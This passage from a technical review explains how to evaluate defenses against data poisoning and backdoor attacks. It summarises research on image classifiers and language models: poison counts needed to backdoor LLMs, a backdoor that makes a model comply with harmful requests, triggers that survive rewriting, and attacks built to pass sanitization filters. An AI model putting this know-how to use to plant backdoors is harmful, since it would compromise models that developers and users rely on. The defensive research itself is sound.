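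Some conditions are part of the attack, so they have to stay the same in both measurements. Feature collision's success rate fell to 7% when Schwarzschild and colleagues limited each pixel's change to 8 steps out of 255, and also when they mirrored the target image at test time. The size of the training set has to stay the same too, even if the percentage of poisoned data is fixed. At 1% poison, convex polytope's success rate fell from 100% with 500 training images to 26% with 50,000, while the clean-label backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%.

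Some attacks still work against a modern training recipe. Schwarzschild and colleagues also built a benchmark in which networks train from random weights with SGD, normalization and augmentation, and 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images are poisons. The four attacks above each succeeded less than 3% of the time. Witches' Brew, a newer triggerless attack, succeeded 45% of the time on ResNet-18, which the attacker knew, and 25% and 8% of the time on two networks the attacker didn't know. An evaluator whose chosen attack fails in the undefended counterpart can look for one that succeeds there, so that the defense can be tested against a working attack.

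### Splitting the drop

With both baselines in hand, the evaluator can work out how much of a fall in the attack success rate belongs to the defense. As before, s(P, D) is the attack success rate when pipeline P trains on dataset D, and P₀ is the original attack setup. Let P be the defended pipeline and U its undefended counterpart. Then

s(P₀, D) − s(P, D) = [s(P₀, D) − s(U, D)] + [s(U, D) − s(P, D)]

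The left-hand side is the total drop from the original setup to the defended pipeline. The first bracket is the drop due to changing the pipeline, and the second is the drop due to the defense. The equation always holds because s(U, D) cancels out.

The convex polytope attack succeeded 88% of the time in its baseline and 12% with SGD and augmentation. If adding a defense to the second pipeline lowered the rate to 5% (an invented figure), a paper that compared 5% with 88% could claim a reduction of 83 points. But the change of pipeline accounts for 76 of those points, and the defense for only 7. With the 19.09% from the main text as the undefended rate, the defense would account for about 14 points.

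The same 5% could also be a much better result. The table below keeps the 88% and the invented 5% and changes only the corresponding figure without the defense.

| Undefended counterpart | Success without the defense | Success with it (invented) | Drop due to the pipeline | Drop due to the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD and augmentation | 12% | 5% | 76 points | 7 points |
| MobileNetV2, unknown to the attacker | 16% | 5% | 72 points | 11 points |
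| Features pre-trained on CIFAR-100 | 100% | 5% | −12 points | 95 points |

The total is 83 points in every row. In the last row, the new pipeline helps the attacker, so comparing 5% with 88% understates the defense's effect. That row also uses new poisons, so its −12 points combine the effects of the poisons and the pipeline.

When an attack succeeds only 12% of the time without a defense, even a perfect defense can lower that rate by at most 12 points, and with 100 trials per figure, a difference of 7 points could easily be chance. If the undefended rate is close to zero, as with the single-pixel attack that Alex and colleagues tried on traffic signs, the test can't show whether the defense works.

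The reduction credited to the defense also depends on the setup in which it is measured. The same defense might cut the convex polytope attack's success rate from 88% to 20% in the original setup, a drop of 68 percentage points instead of 7. Both figures would be correct for their own pipelines, so it is better to report every success rate with its pipeline than a single reduction.

### Training recipes for language models

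The 2021 experiments used small image networks, but much of the recent work on poisoning concerns language models, where the attacks are often cruder. The attacker writes documents in which a trigger phrase comes just before the behavior they want the model to learn. These documents aren't tailored to any network's features, so one might expect them to work in almost any pipeline.

The number of poisoned documents an attack needs can stay nearly constant as models get larger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger was followed by gibberish. At every size, 250 documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after the trigger, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times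 as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs still depends on the training settings. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service on 1,000 examples, some of which taught it to switch to German after a trigger. With the service's learning-rate multiplier set to 16, about 20 poisoned examples pushed the attack success rate above 80%, but with the multiplier set to 1, it took about 90. Even with no defense in place, an attacker with 50 poisoned examples would probably pass 80% at a multiplier of 16 but not at a multiplier of 1.

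The order of the data also affected the attack. In experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, the attack worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through training. If they all came at the start, the clean data that followed mostly erased the backdoor. If they all came at the end, 100 or more were effective at a constant learning rate, but not when the rate declined steadily, because the last weight updates were so small.

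A lower learning rate, one that declines during training, and a final stretch of clean data can each weaken a backdoor. If a defense's training pipeline includes any of these, the undefended model used for comparison has to be trained with them too, unless they are the defense being tested. Researchers can't always match these settings on a hosted service. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests, and Souly and colleagues couldn't determine why, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning procedure.

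The evidence on when to stop training is mixed. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), which includes experiments with gibberish and with text that switches to French, sensitivity to poison depended on both model size and how far training had progressed. But Souly and colleagues poisoned one model at three points in its pre-training, at the same learning rate, and found that it learned to switch languages about equally fast each time.

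### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, describe a poison that is much more sensitive to the training setup. They told a copy of the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Its answers contained only numbers. They then fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users or for no named user, the model answered in German on 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect.

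Clarke and colleagues argue that the number task and the name always occur together in the poisons, so the model has no reason to connect German with the name in particular. The ordinary lists show the task without the name or the influence of German, which leaves the name as the distinguishing feature. When they replaced the ordinary lists with general instructions and answers, the rate went back to 0%.

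An evaluator who tested these poisons without the rest of the training data would conclude that the attack doesn't work. Both baselines therefore need the full data mixture that the trainer would use. A defense that discards a lot of clean data along with the suspicious examples might also suppress this attack by removing the contrast, even if it missed most of the poisons.

Other settings could also make the attack fail. On a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, the attack worked with the AdamW optimizer but never with plain SGD. When Clarke and colleagues mixed 500 poisons with 100,000 clean examples for Qwen3-8B, batches of 16, 32 or 64 examples gave 0% in all nine runs. With batches of 256, the three runs peaked at 24%, 2% and 24%. A batch of about 200 examples contains one poison on average, which is close to the batch size at which the attack began to work.

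These results come from two small language models and from poisons made to demonstrate the effect. Nearly all the runs trained only a small set of added weights. But the effect also appeared in a digit classifier much like the one Gu and colleagues attacked. The poisons were 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a corner patch and the label 7. After training on these poisons and some correctly labeled higher digits, the network classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 raised that share to 60.5%.

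Attackers can also optimize poisons for language models, as they do for images. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2025) crafted training text that teaches a model a secret response without containing that response. They needed a clean model trained with hyperparameters and infrastructure similar to the victim's. This suggests that such poisons, like feature collision, depend on the training pipeline, so an evaluator who reuses them in a different pipeline should expect them to be somewhat weaker.

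### Data preparation and the training objective

Data preparation is also part of the pipeline, and *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) treats it as part of the attack surface. The attacker publishes a poisoned benchmark, or poisoned training data advertised as improving scores on one, and developers who want a higher score train on it. Some developers use the material as it is, while others have a language model rewrite the test questions and may then discard any rewrite that is too similar to the original.

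Wu, Hong and colleagues compared triggers on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with 5% of the questions poisoned. When the developer trained on the questions directly, the attack succeeded 86.4% of the time with invisible characters as the trigger and 99.2% of the time with questions about AI. Three language models then rewrote the questions. No triggers made of rare words survived, and the invisible characters survived in at most 0.8% of the poisoned examples. The topic of AI and a trigger that put the answer letters in parentheses each survived in over 99%.

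If a developer routinely rewrites training data, the rewriting removes rare-word triggers before any defense runs. An evaluator who tests a defense against such a trigger in this pipeline, without also running the attack with no defense, will credit the defense with stopping an attack that never reached the model.

Rewriting can also help the attacker. With the parentheses trigger and 1% poison, the attack on Qwen2.5-3B succeeded 56.2% of the time when the developer reused the questions directly and more than 92% after rewriting. Direct reuse repeated each question four times, whereas rewriting produced four different versions, and the model may have learned the trigger more thoroughly from that variety. Wu, Hong and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so small differences between their figures are unreliable, but this difference is large.

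The training objective may matter even more. The attack succeeded 82% to 100% of the time across the 30 main configurations, which all used supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains a model to favor one of two answers to the same prompt. With 10% of the DPO pairs poisoned, the attack succeeded only 30% of the time on one model and 7% on another. Both models had learned to favor the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but they seldom wrote such answers to new prompts.

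The DPO tests used different models and a different task from the main experiments, so they don't show how much of the fall is due to the objective. Measuring that would require training the same model on the same task with each objective. If a developer switches from supervised fine-tuning to DPO and adds a defense at the same time, they need a DPO run without the defense before claiming that the defense worked.

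## Testing a defense inside its own training pipeline

Once the attack works in the same pipeline without the defense, the evaluator can add the defense and train again. In the simplest case to test, the defender runs the training, and the attacker can only supply data and did not design the poisons to evade the defense.

Four defenses from 2021 and 2022 fit this case. They were originally tested on small image classifiers, mostly with CIFAR-10. All four keep the architecture unchanged but differ widely in how much of the rest of the pipeline they replace.

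| | Anti-backdoor learning | DBD | EPIC | Adversarial training against poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | all images | all images, but about half lose their labels in the last stage | drops some images during training | alters images in every batch |
| Augmentation | unchanged | much stronger | unchanged | unchanged, apart from the altered images |
| Loss | new | new in each of three stages | unchanged | unchanged |
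| Optimizer and schedule | split into two stages | new in each of three stages | unchanged | unchanged |

### Unlearning what the network fits first

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues assume that the defender controls training but doesn't know which images are poisoned, or how many. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, once for each of nine attacks, and tracked the loss on clean and poisoned images separately. The loss on the poisoned images fell faster for all nine attacks, and for six of them it was almost zero after two epochs.

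The obvious defense is to discard the images with the lowest loss after a few epochs, but this fails for two reasons. Some poisoned images still have a high loss at that point, and certain attacks succeed with as few as 50 poisoned images. If the defender waits longer, many clean images have a low loss too. Anti-backdoor learning therefore widens the gap before it selects anything:

1. In early training, the trainer replaces the loss ℓ of each image with sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, where γ is 0.5. Above 0.5, training lowers the loss as usual. Below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. Clean images get stuck near 0.5, while the loss on poisoned images drops so fast that it slips past.
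2. When the average loss stabilizes, the trainer isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss.
3. For the rest of the training, the trainer minimizes the average loss on the other images minus the average loss on the isolated ones. The minus sign makes the network unlearn the isolated images.

Isolating a few poisoned images can be enough because a trigger is usually linked to a single class, and unlearning that link on some images also removes it for the rest. Li and colleagues report that isolating 1% was enough even when half of the training set was poisoned. Across the ten attacks they tested, clean accuracy was close to that of a network trained on clean data, and attack success was close to random guessing. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 3.0% and the clean accuracy was 86.1%.

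The defense was tested against attacks run without image augmentation, because augmentation weakens backdoors. This gave the defense a working attack to stop, but few companies would train this way, since augmentation usually makes a network more accurate. A company that augments its images would have to check that its network still fits poisoned images early in training before relying on the defense.

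Later work casts doubt on that assumption even when the augmentation is unchanged. Alex and colleagues found that their adapted version of the defense barely affected a patch attack on CIFAR-10. They also compared the loss on clean images with the loss under seven attacks. The network learned some of the backdoors faster than the clean images and others more slowly, so a search for low loss will miss the slower ones.

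Their own defense, BaDLoss, looks for any unusual pattern in an image's loss. It records each image's loss over 30 epochs, compares the record with those of 250 images known to be clean, discards the 40% of the training set that differs most and retrains. With several attacks in the dataset at once, the average attack success rate under BaDLoss was 8.0% on CIFAR-10 and 10.3% on the German traffic signs, compared with 64.5% and 84.3% for the other defenses they tried. The traffic-sign result is more informative because Alex and colleagues tuned the defenses on CIFAR-10. Unlike anti-backdoor learning, BaDLoss needs some images known to be clean.

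### Learning features without labels

After ordinary training on poisoned data, the stamped images form their own cluster in the network's feature space. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, found that this cluster disappears if the network learns its features without labels. Each stamped image then lies near images of the same kind of object. Their three-stage defense, DBD, builds on this finding.

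1. The trainer removes all labels and trains the backbone, meaning every layer except the fully connected ones at the end, for 100 epochs. The training is self-supervised, so the images themselves provide the learning signal. The method, SimCLR, makes two altered copies of each image by cropping, distorting the colors and blurring. It trains the network to give both copies similar features and to give different images different features.
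2. The trainer freezes the backbone, restores the labels and trains the last layers for 10 epochs. A stamped airplane labeled "cat" has the features of an airplane, so the label fits badly and the loss stays high. The half of the images with the lowest loss count as credible.
3. The credible images keep their labels and the others lose theirs. The trainer then fine-tunes the whole network for 190 epochs with MixMatch, a semi-supervised method that guesses labels for the unlabeled images. After every epoch, the trainer selects the credible half again.

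The second stage uses symmetric cross-entropy, a loss designed for data with false labels. Ordinary cross-entropy H(p, q) measures how poorly the network's prediction p fits the given label q. The symmetric version, H(p, q) + H(q, p), leaves a wider gap between clean and poisoned images.

On CIFAR-10, the filter let only 8 of 2,500 BadNets poisons into the 25,000 credible images. The main results below are for ResNet-18 with 5% poison (2.5% for the clean-label backdoor).

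| | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, DBD | Clean accuracy, no defense | Clean accuracy, DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 100% | 1.0% | 94.9% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 98.3% | 1.7% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label backdoor | 99.2% | 0.3% | 94.8% | 91.5% |
| 30 ImageNet classes, BadNets | 90.5% | 0.3% | 80.2% | 81.0% |
| 30 ImageNet classes, Blended | 95.6% | 0.2% | 82.1% | 81.6% |

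Huang and colleagues write that DBD lowers accuracy by less than 2 points when defending against attacks with false labels, but they report a loss of 2.5 points for BadNets on CIFAR-10. They also report success against WaNet, which they first had to turn into an attack that only changes the training data.

DBD's first stage reportedly takes about 4 times as much computation as standard training, the second 0.6 times and the third 2 times. If these multiples are per epoch, DBD takes as much computation as 786 ordinary epochs (100 × 4 + 10 × 0.6 + 190 × 2). That is nearly four times the 200 epochs used to train the undefended network.

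### Dropping isolated images

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) presents EPIC, a defense mainly against targeted poisons. The paper tests it mainly against gradient matching, the method behind the Witches' Brew attack. A gradient is the direction in which a training example pushes the network's weights. The attacker alters some images so that they push the weights in the same direction as the target image would if it had the attacker's label.

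Most of these alterations don't succeed. In one set of 500 poisons, Yang and colleagues found that 8% were responsible for the whole attack when the network trained from scratch. The gradients of these effective poisons soon stop resembling those of other images in their class. They don't resemble one another either, because each poison started from a different photograph. EPIC removes images that are isolated in this way:

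1. The trainer trains normally for a warm-up period.
2. For every image, the trainer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of the last layer, which is a cheap substitute for the full gradient.
3. In each class, the trainer picks a set S of central images, called medoids. The aim is to minimize Σᵢ minⱼ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖, where i runs over all images in the class, j runs over S, and g is the gradient.
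4. Each image joins its nearest medoid. A medoid that no other image joins is isolated, and the trainer drops it for good.
5. The trainer continues for T epochs and returns to step 2.

The version called EPIC-0.1 uses 10% of the images as medoids after a warm-up of 10 epochs. EPIC-0.3 uses 30% after 30 epochs.

EPIC's rule for dropping images is easy to add to another pipeline because it doesn't change the loss, optimizer or augmentation. The rule worked less well against Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack that also matches gradients. It reduced attack success from 78.5% to 11.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 88.3%. When only the last layer was trained, EPIC reduced the success of Bullseye Polytope, a feature-matching attack, from 86% to 1% with no loss of accuracy.

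### Practicing on simulated poisons

Adversarial training normally makes a network robust to small, hostile changes in its test inputs by showing it such inputs during training. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, do the same with poisons. For every batch, the trainer plays the attacker first:

1. Split the batch at random into stand-in poisons and stand-in targets. A setting s fixes the expected share of poisons, for example 0.75.
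2. Give the targets a false label, namely the most common label among the stand-in poisons.
3. Run a short attack, five steps of gradient matching, to alter the poisons so that they would teach the current network the false label.
4. Put the altered poisons and the targets back together with the labels they had in the dataset, and update the network on them.

This defense trains the network to classify the targets correctly when poisons are present. It doesn't need to identify the real poisons, so it has no filter that could miss them.

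Geiping and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs. In 20 trials, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time without the defense and never with the defense at s = 0.75. The defense lowered clean accuracy from 92.0% to 88.3% and lengthened training from 16 minutes to 4 hours 14 minutes. This test was harder than those of the other three defenses because the attacker had prepared the poisons on a network trained with the defense.

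When Yang and colleagues ran the same defense on a different graphics card, training took 2 hours 26 minutes, while undefended training still took about 15 minutes. The slowdown was 10-fold, compared with 16-fold in the other test. Anyone who reports a training time should also give the undefended time on the same machine, and readers should expect the ratio to vary.

### A short pipeline and a long one

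Some defenses are so slow that researchers test them in a shortened pipeline. Yang and colleagues used both a 40-epoch and a 200-epoch pipeline, with the same network and the same 100 ready-made datasets poisoned by gradient matching.

| | Attack success, 40 epochs | Clean accuracy | Time | Attack success, 200 epochs | Clean accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 25% | 92.5% | 0:15 | 45% | 95.0% | 1:18 |
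| Spectral Signatures | 17% | 90.1% | 0:40 | 10% | 93.0% | 3:22 |
| EPIC-0.1 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 0:22 | 2.3% | 92.5% | 1:50 |
| EPIC-0.3 | 1.0% | 87.0% | 0:17 | 0.7% | 87.1% | 1:28 |
| Adversarial training, s = 0.5 | 1% | 90.7% | 2:02 | not run | not run | not run |

Longer training nearly doubled the undefended attack's success rate. With EPIC-0.1, the attack succeeded about equally often in both pipelines, so the defense lowered the success rate by 22 percentage points in the short pipeline and 43 in the long one. The effect of Spectral Signatures changed even more, from a reduction of only 8 points in the short pipeline, which looks like a failure, to 35 in the long one.

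The two pipelines also differ in T, the number of epochs between rounds of dropping, which Yang and colleagues set to 2 in the short pipeline and 10 in the long one. That is one-twentieth of each run, which seems sensible. If they had kept T at 2 for 200 epochs, EPIC-0.1 would have had 95 rounds in which to drop images, many of them clean. But the warm-up stayed the same length, so the number of rounds still rose in the long pipeline, from 15 to 19 for EPIC-0.1 and from 5 to 17 for EPIC-0.3.

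The learning rate also first drops at different times, epoch 25 in the short pipeline and epoch 100 in the long one. EPIC-0.3 therefore starts removing images after the first drop in the short pipeline but 70 epochs before it in the long one. Each defended figure can still be compared with the undefended figure for the same pipeline, but readers can't tell from the table how EPIC with fixed settings responds to longer training.

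A defender who expects to change the length of training should decide beforehand how to adjust the defense's settings to match, for example by fixing T as a fraction of the run. Choosing the setting that gives the lowest attack success rate is possible only in a laboratory, where the evaluator knows the target.

The short pipeline also limits the comparison between EPIC and adversarial training. At 40 epochs, adversarial training with s = 0.5 let through one attack in 100 and EPIC-0.1 let through about three, at nearly the same accuracy, but EPIC was more than five times as fast. At the same speed, 200 epochs of adversarial training would take around ten hours, and the 40-epoch results don't show how well it would perform after that many epochs.

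### Augmentation in the attack or out of the training

Geiping and colleagues' training pipeline flips and crops images at random, which defeats many older attacks, so they built the augmentation into the attacks. At each step of making a poison, they applied a random flip or crop and adjusted the original pixels according to their effect on the transformed image. The resulting poison tends to work however the defender crops it. They could therefore keep the defender's pipeline intact and still test the defense against an attack with a 90% success rate.

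Geiping and colleagues couldn't do this with MetaPoison because they had downloaded ready-made poisons aimed at ten photographs of birds. These poisons were made for training without augmentation, so they switched augmentation off. The attack succeeded 69.5% of the time without the defense and 10% of the time, or on one of the ten birds, with it. The defense lowered clean accuracy from 86.1% to 81.3%. Even the undefended network was about 6 points less accurate than the one trained with augmentation.

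Both choices test the defense against a working attack, but they support different claims. The gradient-matching result applies to a company that flips and crops its training images. The MetaPoison result shows that the defense can stop this attack where it works, but not how much danger such a company faces. One more run, with the same poisons and augmentation but no defense, would have shown whether the company needs a defense against these poisons.

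Geiping and colleagues chose a setting in which the convex polytope attack succeeds. They took features from a network trained on CIFAR-100 and trained only the last layer, for 10 epochs with Adam. The attack succeeded 90% of the time without the defense and 40% with it, the highest rate against the defense of any targeted attack they tried. The 40% figure has a standard error of 16 points, but the defense may still be considerably weaker outside the pipeline in which they mainly tested it.

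### Replacing one component at a time

Comparing a defense with its undefended counterpart measures the effect of the whole defense. To find out which component is responsible, an evaluator needs a component ablation, which means replacing one component with its ordinary equivalent, retraining on the same poisoned data and measuring again. Huang and colleagues did this for DBD on CIFAR-10, and the accuracies below come from their BadNets runs.

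| | BadNets success | Blended success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 98.3% | 94.9% |
| DBD, but with a backbone trained on labels | 100% | 99.9% | 93.7% |
| Self-supervised backbone, last layers trained with ordinary loss | 5.2% | 12.2% | 82.3% |
| Same, with symmetric cross-entropy | 5.1% | 6.2% | 82.3% |
| Same, then last layers tuned on credible images | 4.0% | 3.7% | 78.9% |
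| Full DBD | 1.0% | 1.7% | 92.4% |

In DBD, the self-supervised backbone provides nearly all the protection, and fine-tuning the whole network recovers most of the lost accuracy. Without that backbone, the rest of the defense does nothing against either attack, probably because a backbone trained on labels has already learned the trigger, so the poisoned images have a low loss and are treated as credible.

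The components' separate effects don't sum to the effect of the whole defense, because each component depends on the others. Going back to a backbone trained on labels raises the success rate of BadNets by 99 points, and leaving out everything after the second stage raises it by 4. The whole defense lowers it by only 99 points, less than the combined 103. Reporting the result of every run is therefore better than assigning each component a share of the credit.

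An ablation also needs to hold the rest of the training constant, including its length, which is the easiest part to overlook. DBD trains for 300 epochs in total, while the undefended network trains for 200. The difference hardly matters for BadNets, which already succeeds every time, but it could matter a great deal for an attack like gradient matching.

Data augmentation can itself be a defense. Geiping and colleagues stamped a small Firefox logo on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and the backdoor succeeded 79.7% of the time. When they trained with CutMix, a common augmentation that pastes a piece of one image into another, the success rate fell to 25.6%. Accuracy dropped by half a percentage point, and training took no longer. A company that already uses CutMix therefore also needs to use it when training the undefended model for comparison.

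DBD's ablation doesn't separate the effect of removing labels from the effect of stronger augmentation. The first stage removes the labels and also adds color distortion and blur, which aren't used to train the undefended network. Huang and colleagues credit both changes, since the distortions damage the trigger and the missing labels keep the network from linking it to a class. They didn't train a network on labels with the same strong augmentation, so either change could account for more of the drop from 100% to 5%.

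Tuning matters because some defenses work only in a narrow range of settings. Differentially private SGD limits the influence of single examples by adding noise to the weight updates. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the BadNets attack succeeded almost 100% of the time at a noise level of 0.3 and 14.6% of the time at 0.5. For each attack, they searched for the best settings of this method and one other competitor, but kept DBD's filtering rate at 50%. The competitors' advantage makes DBD's better results more convincing. In an ablation, every version should get the same amount of tuning.

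EPIC would need its own control, in which the same number of random images are dropped at the same epochs. A network that trains on fewer images receives fewer weight updates per epoch, which could weaken an attack regardless of which images are missing. Yang and colleagues compared their rule with dropping the images that had the highest loss or the lowest confidence, and both alternatives removed more clean images and missed many effective poisons. That comparison counted the images each rule removed, so it doesn't show how much the smaller dataset contributed to the fall in attack success.

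### Defenses that come as a whole

Some parts of DBD can't be swapped for an ordinary equivalent. SimCLR trains a network to match two altered (augmented) copies of the same image. Without the alterations, the copies would be identical and the network would learn nothing from matching them. An evaluator therefore can't remove augmentation from SimCLR, but can add the same augmentation to ordinary training.

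The other stages are also hard to separate. The filter in the second stage relies on features from the first. The third stage, fine-tuning, uses MixMatch, which blends pairs of images, a technique called mixup. Geiping and colleagues list mixup among the existing defenses against poisoning and show that it is a special case of their own method. Fine-tuning may therefore provide protection that doesn't depend on which images were chosen as credible.

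Huang and colleagues replaced SimCLR in DBD with two other self-supervised methods, and symmetric cross-entropy with two other losses. Attack success stayed below 2% every time, so DBD evidently doesn't depend on one particular algorithm at either step. But the other self-supervised methods also learn from heavily altered copies of the training examples, so the swaps can't separate the effect of augmentation from the effect of training without labels.

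The optimizer and schedule are also part of the defense. The first stage uses SGD with batches of 512 and a learning rate of 0.4, and the third uses Adam with batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.002. An evaluator who ran DBD with the schedule from an old attack might get poor features and a poor filter, and the result would be a poor measure of how well DBD resists backdoors. The published figures support the claim that the complete recipe resists these attacks, but they are much weaker evidence that training without labels would do so in another recipe.

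Anti-backdoor learning and EPIC are easier to move between training setups because each adds a rule to otherwise unchanged supervised training. An evaluator can test either one in a company's existing pipeline or in the original attack setup.

A company might still want to use part of DBD, for instance by running the first two stages to find the credible half of its images and then training its usual network on that half. Huang and colleagues measured how few poisoned images remain in that half, but not how a network behaves after ordinary training on it. The company would have to test that itself, and should also check clean accuracy, since the network would learn from only half of the data.

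## Letting the attacker prepare for the defended pipeline

Of the four defenses in the previous section, only adversarial training was tested against poisons made with the defense in mind. The other three were tested against poisons designed for ordinary training. Those tests show how well a defended pipeline resists existing attacks, but once a company has used a pipeline for a while, someone may learn how it works and make new poisons for it.

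In practice, the company fixes its pipeline before the attacker chooses its data. An evaluator can therefore fix the pipeline in a test, but must then let the attacker choose data for it. If the evaluator instead takes poisons from an old paper, which were made for a different pipeline, a success rate of 2% might mean only that the poisons are out of date. A fixed pipeline is a fair test only if the attack is adaptive, meaning that the attacker designs or tunes it with knowledge of the defense.

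### Poisoning as a two-level problem

An attacker who wants the best possible poison has to solve one problem that contains another. Let T_P(D, r) be the weights that pipeline P produces from dataset D with random seed r, which sets the starting weights and the order of the images. Let A(θ) measure how well a model with weights θ does what the attacker wants, for example the share of stamped images it misclassifies. The attacker's problem is then

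maximize, over D in 𝒟, the average of A(θ) over seeds r,

where θ = T_P(D, r)

The upper line is the attacker's level, where the attacker picks a dataset D from 𝒟, the set of datasets it can bring about. The lower line is the defender's level, where training turns D into a model. The attacker can influence training only through D, and the attacker has to average over seeds because the defender draws the seed after the data arrive.

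The pipeline P affects s(P, D) only through T_P, which includes the augmentation, the loss, the schedule and the defense, along with any step in which the defense discards suspicious images. When an evaluator replaces the original setup P₀ with the defended pipeline P, the attacker's goal and budget stay the same, but every dataset now leads to a different model, so the attacker's best dataset probably changes too. A test that reuses poisons made for P₀ can therefore understate the worst case, max s(P, D), by the amount the attacker would gain from preparing for P.

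Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a neural network. Testing one dataset takes a full training run, and improving a poison requires knowing how the final weights would change if one pixel changed. Attackers therefore replace T_P with an approximation that needs less compute. Feature collision assumes that the network's features stay fixed, and MetaPoison trains surrogate models for a few steps. An adaptive attack needs an approximation that includes the defense, so one way to judge such an attack is to check which parts of the real pipeline its approximation leaves out.

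### Poisons built to pass a filter

The problem is easier for linear classifiers, because training has a single best solution that doesn't depend on a seed. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes attacks on linear classifiers protected by data sanitization, in which the defender removes unusual training examples and trains on the rest. One of the classifiers detected spam after training on 4,137 emails from the Enron company.

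They tested five filters. Two measure an example's distance from its class average, one of them only along the line between the two class averages. The other three flag examples that a first model fits badly, that are far from their nearest neighbors, or that don't fit the main directions of variation in the data. Each filter removed 5% of each class.

The attacker knew the clean training data, the test set, all five filters and the training procedure. It did not know which filter the defender would use, so it tried to get past all of them. It could add examples amounting to 3% of the clean data, with any valid word counts and either label, but change nothing else.

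The attacker's objective was to maximize the trained classifier's test error using added examples that the filters would keep. Koh and colleagues approximated this problem in three ways. All three attacks place the poisoned examples close together, so that each one has near neighbors and looks normal. In two of them, called KKT and min-max, the attacker also chooses a bad model in advance and looks for examples that would lead training towards it. With that model, the attacker can predict which examples the defender's model will fit badly.

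The filters stopped every earlier attack that Koh and colleagues tried. The strongest new attack raised the spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%, whichever filter the defender used. On IMDB movie reviews, the error rose from 12% to 29%. Preparing for the filters was also quick in some cases, as the KKT attack took only 27 seconds to find poisons that raised the spam error to 17%.

These results are strong evidence against the filters as a defense for linear models of this kind. The evidence is weaker for neural networks because, as Koh and colleagues point out, poisons that work with one random seed may fail with another.

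### A defender who tunes after the poison arrives

An evaluator can also be unfair to the defender. Koh and colleagues trained the classifier with regularization, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, with its strength set by a number λ. They chose λ by cross-validation on clean data and told the attacker the value. A real defender's pipeline would include a rule for choosing λ from the collected data, poison included. A test that fixes λ lets the attacker adapt but prevents the pipeline from adjusting λ as it normally would.

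Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, put the tuning into the two-level problem. Their defender has a small validation set of trusted images and picks the λ that gives the lowest loss on it. With L_val as the loss on the trusted images and L_train as the loss on the poisoned training set, the problem is

min over λ, max over the poisons, of L_val(w*)

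where w* minimizes L_train(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The attacker knew everything, including the trusted images and the tuning rule. It could replace up to 35% of the 5,000 training images with any valid images under a false label, but it could not alter the trusted set of 500 or 1,000 images. The models classified images into one of two classes, such as the digits 0 and 8, or airplanes and frogs.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier, the attack was very effective when the defender used no regularization or kept the λ that suited clean data. When the defender tuned λ on the trusted images, the error rose only moderately. The tuned λ increased with the share of poison and then leveled off. A large fixed λ also limited the damage, but it made the model less accurate when there was no poison, especially on CIFAR-10. Tuning avoided that loss of accuracy. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude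 that earlier tests made regularization look less effective than it is because they kept λ constant.

Their formula puts the defender at a slight disadvantage because it lets the attacker respond to λ, whereas in practice the company tunes λ after the attacker has acted. Moving last cannot raise the company's validation loss at the optimum, because for any function of two choices, the max of the min is never larger than the min of the max.

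The benefit of tuning λ depends on the trusted images. If the defender used cross-validation on the scraped data instead, the validation images would contain poison too, and low validation loss would no longer indicate a good λ. A larger trusted set isn't always better, because this attacker can also use it. With tuning, a smaller set gave lower test error on digits and clothing but higher error on CIFAR-10.

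A result from Koh and colleagues seems to contradict this. When they filtered by distance from the class average and kept the poisons fixed, stronger regularization generally raised the test error. They argue that a heavily regularized classifier is less able to fit the clean examples and the poisons at the same time. But their poisons made up only 3% of the data, had to pass filters, and were optimized for one value of λ. The two results come from different threat models, so neither supports general advice to regularize more or less. A company that tunes its regularization should include the tuning in the test and let the attacker know the tuning rule.

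### Attacks on a decoy branch

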